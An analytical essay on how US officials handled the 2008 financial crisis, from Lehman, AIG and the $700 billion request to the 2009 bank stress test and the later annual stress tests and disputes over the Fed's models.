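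Plosser agreed that the committee should put less emphasis on systemic risk, which he thought was gradually fading as firms adjusted. Lacker praised Bullard's analysis and complained that people used the term "systemic risk" too loosely for it to guide policy. He had yet to see a convincing case that the markets in which the Fed had intervened were failing in a way that justified the intervention.

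Others interpreted the events of that summer differently. Janet Yellen, president of the San Francisco Fed, said the credit crunch had intensified since June. She feared a loop in which tighter credit raises unemployment, more people lose their homes, banks lose more money and credit tightens again. Rosengren thought the failure of one or more relatively large institutions was a real possibility. Geithner said the risks to growth had probably increased.

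Bullard's argument is stronger than its conclusion suggests, because a firm that expects a borrower to fail can ask for more collateral or stop lending, and many had done so. But the argument assumes that firms knew what they were exposed to, directly and indirectly, and the January staff study had found that some large firms could not add up their own exposures. It also assumes that lenders expected a failing firm to be allowed to fail. The committee had heard evidence against that six weeks earlier, when Dudley reported that lenders were staying with Lehman because the Fed stood behind it, which meant they were counting on a rescue.

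## September and October 2008: decisions made within days

On September 7, 2008, a month after that meeting, the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It had prepared for this decision better than for any that followed. Congress had granted the legal powers in July, and on July 28 Paulson told his staff to find out whether the two companies were solvent, meaning whether their assets were worth more than their debts. Swagel recounts that a Morgan Stanley team went through the books and reported in August that both looked deeply insolvent. The companies' regulator had said as recently as July that they had adequate capital, but the legal definition of capital included tax assets that they could use only once they were profitable again.

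Officials never had that much time again that autumn.

| 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 15 | Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, and Bank of America agrees to buy Merrill Lynch |
| September 16 | The Fed commits $85 billion to AIG; a share in the Reserve Primary Fund falls below one dollar |
| September 18 | Paulson and Bernanke ask congressional leaders for authority to buy bad assets |
| September 19 | The Treasury guarantees money market funds |
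| September 20 | The Treasury sends Congress a request for $700 billion |
| September 29 | The House of Representatives votes the proposal down |
| October 3 | Congress passes an amended law |
| October 13 | The nine largest banks agree to take government capital |

Officials and their critics disagree about what was missing in those weeks. Paulson, Bernanke, Geithner and Swagel have stressed a lack of legal powers and votes. Swagel advises that academics who say the government should "force" banks to do something should name, in the next sentence, the section of US law that allows it. Judge argues in *The First Year* that officials lacked information they could have gathered over the previous year. Both explanations can be true of the same decision, but they differ on whether better information would have changed what officials did under the law at the time.

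### Lehman Brothers

Officials knew from the spring's run tests and the New York Fed's daily reports how fragile Lehman's funding was. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC 2010) cites a report from August 27 that also covered what the firm's clearing banks were doing.

Officials knew much less about Lehman's assets and creditors, and they had not agreed on a plan. On the night of Thursday, September 11, Paulson repeated on a conference call that he would put no public money into the firm. Geithner later wrote that he only then began to worry that Paulson meant it. Swagel says that in the end nobody was willing to buy Lehman, even with as much government help as was realistic. The British bank Barclays had been interested, but Judge cites reporting that the Fed had not talked to the British authorities early enough to keep that option open. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September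 15.

Baxter (2010), a Federal Reserve lawyer, told the commission that the question of why the Fed "allowed" Lehman to fail rests on a false premise, because the agencies had tried to save it. Bernanke has said that they were helpless because the firm was essentially insolvent. The Treasury had no money for a rescue, but the Fed could lend to a nonbank in an emergency against collateral it found satisfactory. Swagel accepts that in principle it could have lent against any assets Lehman had not already pledged. He thinks such a loan would have left bigger losses for the other creditors and would not have saved the firm, but might have allowed a more orderly dissolution.

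Matthews (2014), in *Fed transcripts*, argues that officials chose to let Lehman fail, partly because they disliked intervention. He cites emails in which they considered a $200 billion loan as a gamble that might be worth taking. The economist Laurence Ball has argued that the Fed had the legal power to lend and that Lehman had enough collateral.

The officials' explanation is convincing about capital, which nobody in government could legally have given Lehman, but weaker about a loan. Whether a firm is insolvent depends on the value of its assets, and in June the Fed's team was taking Lehman's own valuations at face value. Bernanke had good reason to think Lehman was short of capital, and he may well have been right that it was insolvent. But the Fed had not worked out how much it could safely lend, which it could have done over the summer without any new law.

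Officials also underestimated the consequences because they lacked information. The Treasury believed that investors had had months to prepare, and Swagel recalls that September 15 felt like a good day there. He says his colleagues did not foresee heavy losses at a money market fund or the shock to foreign investors, who had not expected the government to let Lehman fail. Judge suggests that if the Fed had surveyed other banks' exposure to Lehman, it could have published the figures on the day the firm failed, so that lenders would not have had to guess. But publishing them could have set off a run on any bank with a large exposure.

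### The meeting of September 16

The FOMC met the next morning without Geithner, who was dealing with AIG. According to the opening pages of the transcript, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *FOMC Transcript 2008 Released*, Dudley reported that share prices had fallen by more than 4 percent around the world and that foreign banks were paying 6.44 percent to borrow dollars overnight. The Fed had supplied 70 billion dollars through repo on Monday and another 50 billion early on Tuesday, trying to hold overnight rates near its 2 percent target.

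Several members were nonetheless fairly calm. Bullard said that three large uncertainties had been resolved, the fates of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, of Lehman and of Merrill Lynch, and that this would normally be good for the economy. He wanted to wait and see what effect, "if any", Lehman's bankruptcy would have. He also thought the episode was not too different from the end of Bear Stearns. But JPMorgan had taken on Bear's debts, so Bear's lenders got their money back, while Lehman had no such buyer. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* reports that Lacker said letting Lehman fail would make any future promise to let a firm fail more credible. Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City Fed, thought letting Lehman fail was right because markets had begun to "play" the Treasury and the Fed, according to City A.M.'s *Here's what the Fed thought of too big to fail*.

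The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed's struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) concludes that policymakers had not yet grasped the extent of the crisis. That is fair for most of them, but Rosengren came close to grasping it. He called the handling of Lehman "a calculated bet" that would look much worse if investors ran on money market funds or the repo market shut down. Investors were already running on money market funds. The committee left its interest rate at 2 percent and still predicted moderate growth over time in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008).

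Bernanke told the same meeting that he was "decidedly confused and very muddled". The Levy Institute quotes the remark in an essay about how little the Fed understood the nonbank system. The longer passage in American Banker's *Fed officials found crisis tools lacking, 2008 record shows* shows that Bernanke was talking only about when the government should rescue a firm. He said that officials had no criteria, no money set aside and no clear guidance from Congress. Each time, they had to weigh the downsides of a rescue, including moral hazard (the tendency of firms to take more risk when they expect someone else to bear the losses), against the possible damage from doing nothing. The quotation therefore supports the officials' side of the dispute better than the critics'. Still, estimating the damage from doing nothing required facts about exposures that a clearer law would not have provided.

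### AIG

AIG was meanwhile running out of cash. One of its subsidiaries had in effect insured mortgage securities for banks through credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to pay if a borrower or a security defaults. As AIG's credit rating fell, it had to hand over more collateral under these contracts. It could not renew its commercial paper, and the parent company could not easily draw on its insurance subsidiaries, most of which were regulated. Dudley told the FOMC, in a briefing reprinted by Crane Data, that he expected the parent to run out of money within days and could not say whether it was also insolvent. The Fed committed $85 billion that day.

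Geithner had dealt with AIG more than any other senior Fed official, yet he has written that he had "very little knowledge about the company" until the weekend before the rescue. He thought the Fed might lose tens of billions of dollars.

The New York Fed had received warnings about AIG, which Judge pieces together from memoirs and court filings. AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, met Geithner twice in July, asked whether the Fed could help if AIG ran short of cash, and gave him information about the company's large dealings with Wall Street firms. New York Fed staff then met AIG's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and came away alarmed. In August some staff began asking banks about their exposure to the subsidiary that had sold the swaps. There is evidence that neither Geithner nor other senior officials knew about this work. If so, the Fed lacked, among other things,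 a way to get facts from its own staff to the decision-makers on September 13.

Geithner's explanation is that the Fed had no authority over insurance companies. That was true, but the Fed did not need that authority to learn more about AIG. Long-Term Capital Management had opened its books to Fed officials in 1998, although they did not supervise it. AIG was asking for help, so it would probably have done the same. The Fed also had a team inside Goldman Sachs, which was draining AIG's cash by demanding collateral. Judge's explanation fits this decision better than any other that autumn. With a few months' notice, AIG might have raised capital from investors, or officials could at least have known what they were lending against.

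Officials had good reasons to act. Swagel cites AIG's trillion dollars of assets, its guarantees on retirement savings and bank loans, and the amount of its debt that money market funds held. But there was little time to prepare anything except a loan, and AIG turned out to need capital. The Treasury took over the rescue and restructured it in November.

The loan also weakens the claim that Lehman's insolvency left the Fed no choice, because the Fed lent to AIG without knowing whether AIG was solvent. Geithner answers that AIG's assets had a reasonable chance of exceeding its debts once the panic had passed. He was right, but he had formed that view in a few days about a company he barely knew, and Judge attributes much of the good outcome to luck.

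### The run on money market funds

A money market fund lends its investors' cash for short periods to companies, banks and governments, and aims to keep each share worth one dollar. The Reserve Primary Fund had lent to Lehman. On Monday, September 15, investors tried to withdraw $20 billion. Rosengren told the FOMC the next morning that State Street, the fund's bank, had provided a credit line of $7.5 billion and was unwilling to lend the full amount. State Street had asked the Fed for its position on Monday, the first day of the run, and the Fed had told the bank to make its own business decision.

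On Tuesday the fund "broke the buck", meaning its shares fell below a dollar, and investors began to pull money out of other funds. Swagel puts net withdrawals between September 5 and 19 at roughly 200 billion dollars, more than 7 percent of the funds' assets. Fund managers hoarded their cash and stopped buying commercial paper, which large companies sold to cover everyday costs. Sales of paper lasting more than about 80 days dropped from 13.7 billion dollars on September 12 to 2.4 billion a week later. Companies told the Treasury that they might not make payroll. If they had all turned to their backup credit lines at once, banks would have needed more cash than they had ever planned for.

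Treasury and Fed staff worked out a response on late-night calls and quickly consulted the industry. On Friday morning the Treasury announced a guarantee for money market funds, and the Fed announced loans that would let the funds raise cash without having to sell assets for whatever they could get. No other fund failed. Officials had not foreseen that banks would complain about the guarantee because it gave their depositors a guaranteed alternative.

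A lack of information explains why officials had nothing ready better than a lack of legal authority does, since the Treasury backed the guarantee with its main emergency fund and did not have to ask Congress. Dudley told the FOMC that money funds were more exposed to AIG than to Lehman. Crane Data calls this an error, while Swagel repeats it as fact. It may well have been true of money funds as a whole, but the total could not have revealed that one fund held too much of one borrower's debt. Swagel finds it hard to see how the Treasury could have anticipated the fund's losses. That defence works for the Treasury but less well for the government as a whole, because the SEC supervised money market funds and a survey of exposure to Lehman could have included them.

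### The $700 billion request

By Wednesday, September 17, Paulson had decided that separate rescues would not be enough. He told his staff that the response must be simple and overwhelming, and that Congress must explicitly approve it. He would not ask the Fed to carry out a huge bank rescue or look for a loophole in existing law. On Thursday evening he and Bernanke met with congressional leaders. Two days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with a clause that would bar courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions.

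Swagel traces the Treasury's earlier figure of 500 billion dollars to its "Break the Glass" work that spring. Economists had estimated that American financial institutions would lose 250 billion dollars on mortgage securities, and officials thought that a fund twice that size, together with capital that banks raised privately, would roughly offset the losses. For the 700 billion, Swagel offers a comparison rather than a calculation. American firms held about a trillion dollars of whole loans and another trillion of mortgage securities and similar products, so the fund could have bought roughly a third of the total. That seemed enough to get buyers and sellers to agree on prices again. The comparison makes the figure plausible, but it would fit 600 or 800 billion just as well. Also in September, the Treasury promised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac up to 100 billion dollars of capital each, a sum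 that Swagel admits officials across the department never properly discussed.

The Treasury lacked an estimate of how much capital each bank would need if the economy got worse. Its economic forecasts were not much help. In February its economists had predicted that unemployment would reach 5.5 to 6 percent by the end of the year, or 6.5 percent or more if financial markets deteriorated further than expected. Unemployment was 7.2 percent in December. Swagel says the models were linear, meaning they assumed that each further bit of financial stress would do as much harm as the last. He says the staff had warned of this limitation in their memos.

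The House vote on September 29 is the best evidence for the officials' side of the dispute. Two weeks after Lehman failed, a majority voted no even though the Treasury Secretary and the Fed chairman were pleading for the money. Share prices fell almost 9 percent that day, and on October 3 Congress passed an amended bill with several layers of oversight. Judge argues that a better-informed Fed could have sought and won new powers much earlier, but it is hard to believe that Congress would have approved a fund of this size then.

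Waiting until Congress was frightened enough to act had a drawback. Paulson and Bernanke had to tell the country that the economy was in grave danger, and Americans then watched the House reject the proposed remedy. Swagel believes this contributed to the sudden drop in spending by households and firms in October.

### From buying assets to injecting capital

The Treasury could strengthen banks with this money by buying their mortgage securities or by buying new shares in the banks. Buying shares adds far more capital per dollar. Suppose a bank values its mortgage securities at their market price of 8 billion dollars. News of the government's plan lifts the price to 9 billion, and the Treasury buys them all. The bank's capital is then only 1 billion dollars higher than before the announcement. If the Treasury instead spends the 9 billion on new shares in the bank, the bank's capital rises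 by 9 billion.

Paulson did not want the government to own banks, and Swagel insists that the plan to buy assets was sincere. Bernanke preferred to inject capital into banks from the start. He writes in his memoir, which Judge cites, that Paulson had assured him the law would be broad enough to allow this. Swagel says that no House Republicans would have voted for a request to buy stakes in banks, and that Democrats would not have passed such an unpopular bill alone.

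Markets worsened after the law passed. On October 7 Bernanke held a call to win support for cutting interest rates by half a point. Carrier Management (2014) quotes him admitting that the deterioration was a surprise and that he had expected to keep rates at 2 percent for a long time. The gap between the rate banks charged one another for one-month loans and the expected overnight rate rose from about 2.5 percentage points to nearly 3.5. This gap is a measure of how much banks fear each other's failure.

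Treasury staff had planned to invest in banks alongside private investors, but by then hardly any private investors were willing. Between Thursday, October 9, and Monday, October 13, the staff wrote terms for the government to invest alone. The government could not legally force a healthy bank to accept, so they made the offer attractive. Each bank could sell the Treasury preferred shares worth up to 3 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The shares carried almost no voting rights and paid a dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. The chief executives of the nine largest banks, which held close to half of all US bank assets, came to the Treasury on Monday and agreed. The FDIC announced a guarantee of new bank debt at the same time.

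Swagel attributes the switch to worsening markets, and the dates support this. But the original plan was also slow, for reasons that did not depend on markets. The Treasury meant to buy securities through auctions in which banks competed to sell at the lowest price. By late October officials thought that the programme needed at least 200 billion dollars to make a difference, while the auctions would probably have handled 5 to 10 billion a month. At that pace the purchases would have taken 20 to 40 months. Paulson cancelled them on October 26. The lack of votes explains why he did not openly ask for capital in September, but officials had listed both options in March, and they could legally have worked out over the summer how slow the auctions would be.

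The measure of banks' fear fell to about 1 percentage point after October 13, still twice its level before Lehman failed. Around the end of October, internal New York Fed estimates suggested that banks might need another $100 billion of capital in a moderate recession, and perhaps $250 billion or more on top of that in a severe one. Investors could not see such estimates for individual banks, and that winter their doubts about Citigroup and Bank of America forced the government to support both again.

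## The 2009 bank stress test

Congress approved the Troubled Asset Relief Program in October 2008, and by January 2009 the Treasury had spent $294 billion from it, mostly on capital for banks. Investors still distrusted the banks, which had been slow to recognise losses while reporting healthy capital (Judge 2020, *Stress Testing During Times of War*). The government had checked banks before investing in them, but only to see whether they were viable at that moment (Feldberg and Metrick 2019, *Stress Tests and Policy*). A bank could pass and still fail if the recession deepened.

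On February 10 the Treasury and the bank regulators announced that they would estimate how much capital each of the largest banks would need in a worse recession. They called the exercise the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program and began work on February 25. On May 7 the regulators published the results for each bank, although supervisors normally keep examination findings secret.

### How the test worked

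Every US bank holding company with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2008 had to take part. These 19 firms held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system and more than half of the loans. They included Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had come under the Fed's supervision when they became bank holding companies in September 2008. The insurer MetLife and the car lender GMAC also took part.

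The regulators first wrote two scenarios, set out in the Federal Reserve's design paper, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The baseline's growth and unemployment figures were the average of three surveys of professional forecasters. The "more adverse" scenario was a longer and deeper recession.

| | Baseline 2009 | Baseline 2010 | More adverse 2009 | More adverse 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
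| Change in GDP | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
| Average unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

The staff based the adverse scenario on forecasters' past errors. Those errors implied roughly a 10 percent chance that unemployment would average 10.3 percent or more in 2010, while forecasters' own probability estimates implied about 15 percent. The regulators required each bank to have enough capital for the adverse scenario regardless of its probability, whereas Lehman's mortgage analysts in 2005 had given their worst case little weight.

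In early March the firms submitted their own estimates of losses and revenue for 2009 and 2010. The regulators gave them a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan. In the adverse scenario, for example, the two-year range was 21 to 28 percent for subprime mortgages and 18 to 20 percent for credit card loans. A firm could use a different rate if it had evidence for it. The five firms with the largest trading businesses also had to estimate what they would lose if markets repeated the shocks of late 2008.

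More than 150 examiners, economists and analysts from the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the FDIC then checked these estimates. According to a speech by Bernanke (2009), also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, they looked for missing information and optimistic assumptions, and had firms redo parts of their work. Where they still disagreed with a firm, they changed its loss rates. They also ran their own statistical models on every firm's data. For mortgages, each firm supplied the loan's type, year and size relative to the house's value, along with the borrower's credit score, in a standard format.

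The 2009 stress test corrected a fault in the run tests of spring 2008, in which the New York Fed had let the investment banks help define a severe run. In 2009 the regulators chose the scenario and had an independent benchmark for every bank's estimate. They could also compare the estimates of 19 banks for the same scenario, so an unusually low one stood out.

The regulators made several choices that increased the capital a bank would need. Banks could not count earnings from new lending and generally could not assume cost cuts. They also had to end 2010 with reserves for the losses expected in 2011. Accounting rules for securities that had lost value had just become more lenient, and the staff argued over whether to apply the new rules throughout the test. The regulators allowed them only in the baseline scenario, reasoning that in a worse recession banks might have to sell such securities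 at distressed prices.

For ordinary loans, the regulators were less strict. They counted the payments borrowers would miss but ignored the low prices the loans would fetch if a bank had to sell them. That is reasonable for a bank that can keep its loans until borrowers repay, but it assumes that the bank's own lenders will not suddenly withdraw their money. Bernanke acknowledged that the test left out liquidity risk, which had brought down Bear Stearns. In 2009, the FDIC's guarantees and the Fed's emergency lending limited that risk.

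### The arithmetic for one bank

The regulators measured capital in two ways. Tier 1 capital included common shares and preferred shares, including the preferred shares the Treasury had been buying since October 2008. Tier 1 common capital counted only the common shareholders' stake, which takes losses first. The regulators compared each measure with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. At the end of 2010, after two years of the adverse scenario, a bank had to have Tier 1 capital of at least 6 percent of these assets and Tier 1 common capital of at least 4 percent.

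Regions Financial, an Alabama bank, had $116.3 billion of risk-weighted assets. The other figures below come from the Federal Reserve's results report, also titled *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

| Billions of dollars | Tier 1 common | All Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the end of 2008 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| Plus revenue, after additions to reserves | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Minus losses | 9.2 | 9.2 |
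| Capital left at the end of 2010 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Capital required | 4.7 (4%) | 7.0 (6%) |
| Shortfall | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The regulators published a shortfall of $2.9 billion for Regions. They then subtracted $0.4 billion for steps the bank had taken since December and for its first-quarter results, and told it to add $2.5 billion of common capital. Only $0.4 billion of that had to be new Tier 1 capital. Regions could raise the rest by persuading holders of its preferred shares to exchange them for common shares.

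The full calculation also allowed for taxes, preferred dividends and assets that new accounting rules would bring back onto the balance sheet. These adjustments hardly changed the result for Regions, but for Citigroup the simple sum gives a shortfall of about $73 billion, while the regulators' figure was $92.6 billion.

Citigroup also had the largest gap between the two measures of capital. At the end of 2008, its Tier 1 capital was 11.9 percent of its risk-weighted assets, almost twice the threshold. Its common capital was only 2.3 percent, already below the 4 percent threshold before the regulators subtracted any future losses.

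### The totals

In the adverse scenario, the 19 firms would lose $599 billion over two years, on top of roughly $400 billion that they and the firms they had bought had already lost. They would lose 9.1 percent of the money they had lent, a higher rate than American banks had suffered in any two years since 1920, including the Depression. Ten of the 19 firms did not have enough capital to get through this.

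The ten banks' shortfall was $185 billion when measured at the end of 2008 and $75 billion by the day of publication. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of the adjustments between the two figures, including an exchange of preferred for common shares that it had announced in February. Such an exchange brings in no new money, but it makes the bank safer because the former preferred shareholders now share in losses from the start and the bank no longer owes them a set dividend.

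The ten firms had until June 8 to submit a plan and until November 9 to carry it out. The Treasury promised to provide the capital if they could not raise it from investors. That November, the Fed reported that the ten firms had increased their common equity by more than $77 billion (Dallas Fed, 2009).

Despite that total, one firm, GMAC, missed its target. It needed $11.5 billion and raised $4.6 billion. The regulators reduced its requirement by $1.8 billion, and on December 30 the Treasury put in another $3.8 billion from its programme for the car industry. The other nine firms met their targets, some by a wide margin. Morgan Stanley, for example, needed $1.8 billion and raised $7 billion. The Treasury closed the special capital programme it had set up for the test without spending anything from it.

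Across all 19 firms, common capital grew by 51 percent during 2009, from $412.5 billion to $621.9 billion, while total Tier 1 capital grew by only 1 percent. Banks converted preferred shares into common ones, and several sold new common shares while buying back the Treasury's preferred shares. These changes added little to the firms' total capital but made it far better at absorbing losses.

### How the scenario compared with events

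The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the test in *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) and compared the adverse scenario with the economy's actual path up to early 2010.

Many observers complained in April 2009 that the adverse scenario was too mild. They were right about unemployment, which was higher than in the scenario in every quarter of 2009 and ended the year at 10.0 percent instead of 9.7. But house prices fell by about 2 percent that year, compared with more than 20 percent in the scenario, and GDP also did better, growing again by the third quarter.

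To compare loan losses after only one year, the GAO halved the regulators' two-year loss rates.

| Type of loan | Half the two-year adverse rate | Actual rate at the 19 firms, 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 3.5–4.25% | 1.9% |
| Second mortgages and home equity loans | 6–8% | 4.4% |
| Commercial property | 4.5–6% | 2.3% |
| Business loans | 2.5–4% | 2.5% |
| Credit cards | 9–10% | 10.1% |

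The differences match the errors in the scenario. People who lose their jobs stop paying their credit cards, and card losses were slightly higher than the regulators' range. Mortgage losses depend heavily on house prices, and they were about half what the regulators had allowed for. Some bankers also told the GAO that the loss rates were too high for the scenario the regulators had described.

Halving the rates is crude because losses seldom arrive evenly, and the GAO published its review before the two years were over. The GAO reproduced International Monetary Fund estimates in which banks' two-year loss rate peaked at 7.7 percent in 2010, still below the regulators' 9.1 percent. GMAC was a clear exception to the good overall result, because its losses in several categories in 2009 alone exceeded the estimates for the full two years.

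The regulators never presented the adverse scenario as a forecast, so it is fairer to judge it by whether it led banks to hold enough capital. The GAO's evidence indicates that it did. But the comparison makes the test look a little better than it was, because the new capital may have helped the economy avoid the adverse scenario. Banks with more capital can keep lending, which lets borrowers refinance and makes them less likely to default.

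The GAO judged the process mostly successful and found that most participants thought the agencies had worked together well. The Fed set up a voting system for disputes between the agencies, but they settled nearly all of them by consensus. Some banks complained that the Fed demanded full documentation of their assumptions without fully explaining its own method. Regulators and bankers told the GAO that banks' own stress tests before 2009 had not covered their whole portfolios.

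### Why investors calmed down

Bank shares recovered after the results came out. The cost of insuring large banks' debt against default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). Barr was at the Treasury in 2009 and later became a Federal Reserve governor. Bank lending took longer to recover.

One explanation is that investors learned something new from the test. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, in *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, tested this by measuring how far each bank's shares moved beyond what the wider market would predict. They did this for four events: the announcement on February 10, the Treasury's terms and Bernanke's testimony in late February, the publication of the method in April, and the results in May.

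The shares of the ten banks that turned out to need capital had fallen behind those of the other banks well before February, so investors had already worked out which banks were weak. But when the results came out, the weak banks' shares rose relative to the others. This surprised the researchers, and *Stress Test Success and Bank Opacity* (Morgan, 2011) suggests that investors had feared even larger shortfalls. After allowing for the shortfall that investors seemed to expect at each bank, the researchers found that shares did worse where the announced shortfall was larger, so investors seem to have learned from the size of each shortfall.

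This is decent evidence, though it comes from 19 firms and a single set of announcements. The researchers also had to infer investors' expectations from how each bank's shares reacted in late February, when Bernanke told Congress that the government would not use the results to nationalise banks and the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital. The weak banks' shares rose on that news too. Moreover, share prices reflect the views of owners, while a run depends on lenders, who may have cared much less about the exact size of a shortfall that the Treasury had promised to fill.

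Judge gives that promise a larger part in the explanation. Regulators who look for bad news during a panic may make the panic worse, so they have good reason not to look and even better reason not to publish what they find. In early 2009 they could do both because the Treasury had the money to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not raise capital elsewhere. In a later essay in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Judge calls this backing critical to the test's rigour and credibility. On this view, the money made honest information possible even if the Treasury never spent it.

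Judge's best evidence is the European stress test of 2010. European authorities tested 91 banks in 20 countries and published detailed results for each one, but markets barely reacted, and several banks that had passed later got into trouble. The European regulators had no authority to carry out a massive recapitalisation, and investors knew it. An accurate test might have started a crisis that the regulators could not stop, and Judge thinks this is at least part of why the results were so rosy. The comparison supports the argument but doesn't prove it, because the European test differed from the American one in many other ways.

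The same incentive could have distorted the American test, because regulators with a limited fund might prefer a shortfall that fits inside it. The published shortfall of $75 billion was well within the fund, but the loss estimates behind it do not look too low. The regulators estimated a two-year loss rate of 9.1 percent, and Bernanke compared this with two outside studies from that spring, whose equivalent rates were about 8 and 9.5 percent. Actual losses in 2009 were mostly lower than the regulators had estimated.

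A less flattering explanation is that the government had in effect promised that no large bank would fail. Regulators said that needing more capital did not mean a bank was insolvent. They offered public capital to all 19 firms and ruled out using the results to nationalise any of them. A lender could reasonably conclude that every bank on the list was safe, whatever its figures. If this explanation is right, the detailed loss estimates mattered mainly because they made a government guarantee look like an assessment of the banks.

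Such a promise must have helped, but it probably would not have been enough. The second rescues of Citigroup and Bank of America that winter had not restored confidence. By March, after the Treasury had made its new commitment, the Dow Jones share index was 53 percent below its 2007 peak. A guarantee also does not readily explain why, as Morgan and colleagues found, shareholders reacted to the size of each bank's shortfall. That reaction makes more sense if people were reading the results.

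Judge accepts that nobody can cleanly separate the value of the information from that of the capital, because the same exercise provided both. Still, one looks harder to replace than the other. The October capital injections gave banks large sums but left investors in doubt about how much more each bank might need. The European test published a great deal of information but had no recapitalisation fund behind it, and investors ignored the results. Of the three efforts, only the American test combined credible figures with the means to act on them, and it is the only one that clearly worked.

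### What the regulators already had

Barr calls the test "an ad hoc measure", and the regulators improvised much of it. Feldberg (2024), who worked on it as a Federal Reserve analyst, remembers it as "a revelation and a revolution" in supervision. Examiners who were used to studying a bank's current balance sheet and risk management had to estimate losses two years ahead for 19 firms at once. They built some of the models during the exercise, and banks told the GAO that gathering the data was among their hardest tasks.

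The regulators had existing powers, models and data to work with. Examiners already worked inside the banks and had the legal right to demand their records. Some of the loss models were already in use for routine supervision, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency contributed others of its own. The forecasts came from published surveys, and the 6 percent threshold came from the existing definition of a "well capitalized" bank. The guarantees and capital provided the previous autumn had also given the regulators time, so they had ten weeks for this work, compared with the roughly four days officials had for Bear Stearns.

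Most of what the 2009 test needed had existed a year earlier, at least for commercial banks. The review of large banks that Rosengren proposed in January 2008 would have been a small version of the same test. The main things missing were supervisory power over the investment banks and money to cover any capital shortfalls, both of which came only after Lehman failed.

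## Annual stress tests and the bank failures of March 2023

Congress made the stress test permanent in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires the Federal Reserve to test large banks every year. In 2011 the Fed added a yearly review of how each large bank planned its capital. If a bank did badly in the test or its planning looked poor, the Fed could restrict its dividends and share buybacks, which pay capital out to shareholders.

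Barr explains that in the 2009 emergency test, banks estimated their own losses and examiners corrected them, whereas in the permanent test the Fed calculates most losses with its own models. The Fed also makes some parts of the scenario harsher when the economy is strong. For example, unemployment in the scenario must always peak at 10 percent or more, so it rises most when actual unemployment is low. This is a sensible response to the years before 2007, when rising house prices made borrowers look safer than they were.

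Banks supply the data in regular filings, some monthly, that cover individual mortgages and credit card accounts. The models estimate how likely each borrower is to default in the scenario and how much of the debt the bank would lose. If a company owes $10 million, has an 8 percent chance of defaulting and would leave 40 percent of the debt unpaid, the expected loss is $320,000. The Fed adds up the bank's losses, subtracts them from its projected revenue and calculates its capital over the next nine quarters.

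The test covers banks with at least $100 billion of assets. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the largest take it every year, while most of those with less than $250 billion have to take it only in even-numbered years.

### From a test result to a capital requirement

Since 2020 a bank's stress test result has directly determined part of its legal capital requirement. Every bank must have common equity worth at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Common equity is the successor to the common capital measured in 2009. Each tested bank must also hold a stress capital buffer equal to the fall in its capital ratio during the test plus one year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. The table shows this calculation for two imaginary banks, each with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

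| Percent of risk-weighted assets | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Lowest capital in the test | 8.5 | 10.4 |
| Fall in capital | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| One year of planned dividends | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stress capital buffer | 4.0 | 2.5 (the floor) |
| Minimum for every bank | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total requirement | 8.5 | 7.0 |

Bank A has to hold $8.5 billion in capital and Bank B $7 billion, although they are the same size. A bank whose capital falls into its buffer can stay open but has to limit its payouts. The very largest banks also face a capital surcharge.

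Large banks' common equity has grown from roughly 5 percent of risk-weighted assets around the time of the crisis to 12 percent or more, and Barr partly credits the stress tests. But he thinks the 2020 change may have made them less useful. The Fed gave up its power to reject a bank's capital plan for poor planning alone, and it now has less room to account for a bank's unusual business.

### The dispute over the models

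Because of the buffer, the Fed's modelling choices affected how much capital a bank was legally required to hold. If the Fed changed an assumption and Bank A's capital fell by one more point in the test, Bank A would need another $1 billion of capital. Bank A could not fully check the model behind that figure. The Fed had been publishing more about its methods since 2019, but not the complete models. GAO (2024) interviewed representatives of 12 banks, who generally thought the test had improved since 2017. Some banks and industry groups still wanted more information and more time to meet new requirements.

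Banks also want steadier results. Across all the tested banks, the capital ratio fell by 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test and by 1.8 points in 2025. Some of that difference may be because many smaller banks did not take part in the 2025 test, but a bank that plans its dividends years ahead can fairly complain about results that vary this much.

In December 2024 the Fed said it would revise the test, and several bank associations sued it later that month. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, defended the resulting proposals as a way to avoid litigation and promote due process, according to MLex's *US Fed proposal aims to boost transparency, accountability of annual stress test* (2025). The due process argument is serious, because an agency that can make a company hold another billion dollars should normally have to show how it reached the figure.

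Critics answer that banks will adjust their portfolios to suit a test they can predict, as some did in the late 2010s by buying what Barr calls "macro hedges". Suppose Bank A buys a short-term option that pays $1 billion if share prices collapse. The option is cheap because investors think a collapse is very unlikely. Share prices collapse in the Fed's scenario, so Bank A's capital falls by 2.5 points instead of 3.5, and its capital requirement drops by $1 billion. But the option soon expires, and replacing it would be extremely expensive once a real recession had begun. Barr says such hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars until supervisors dealt with the practice.

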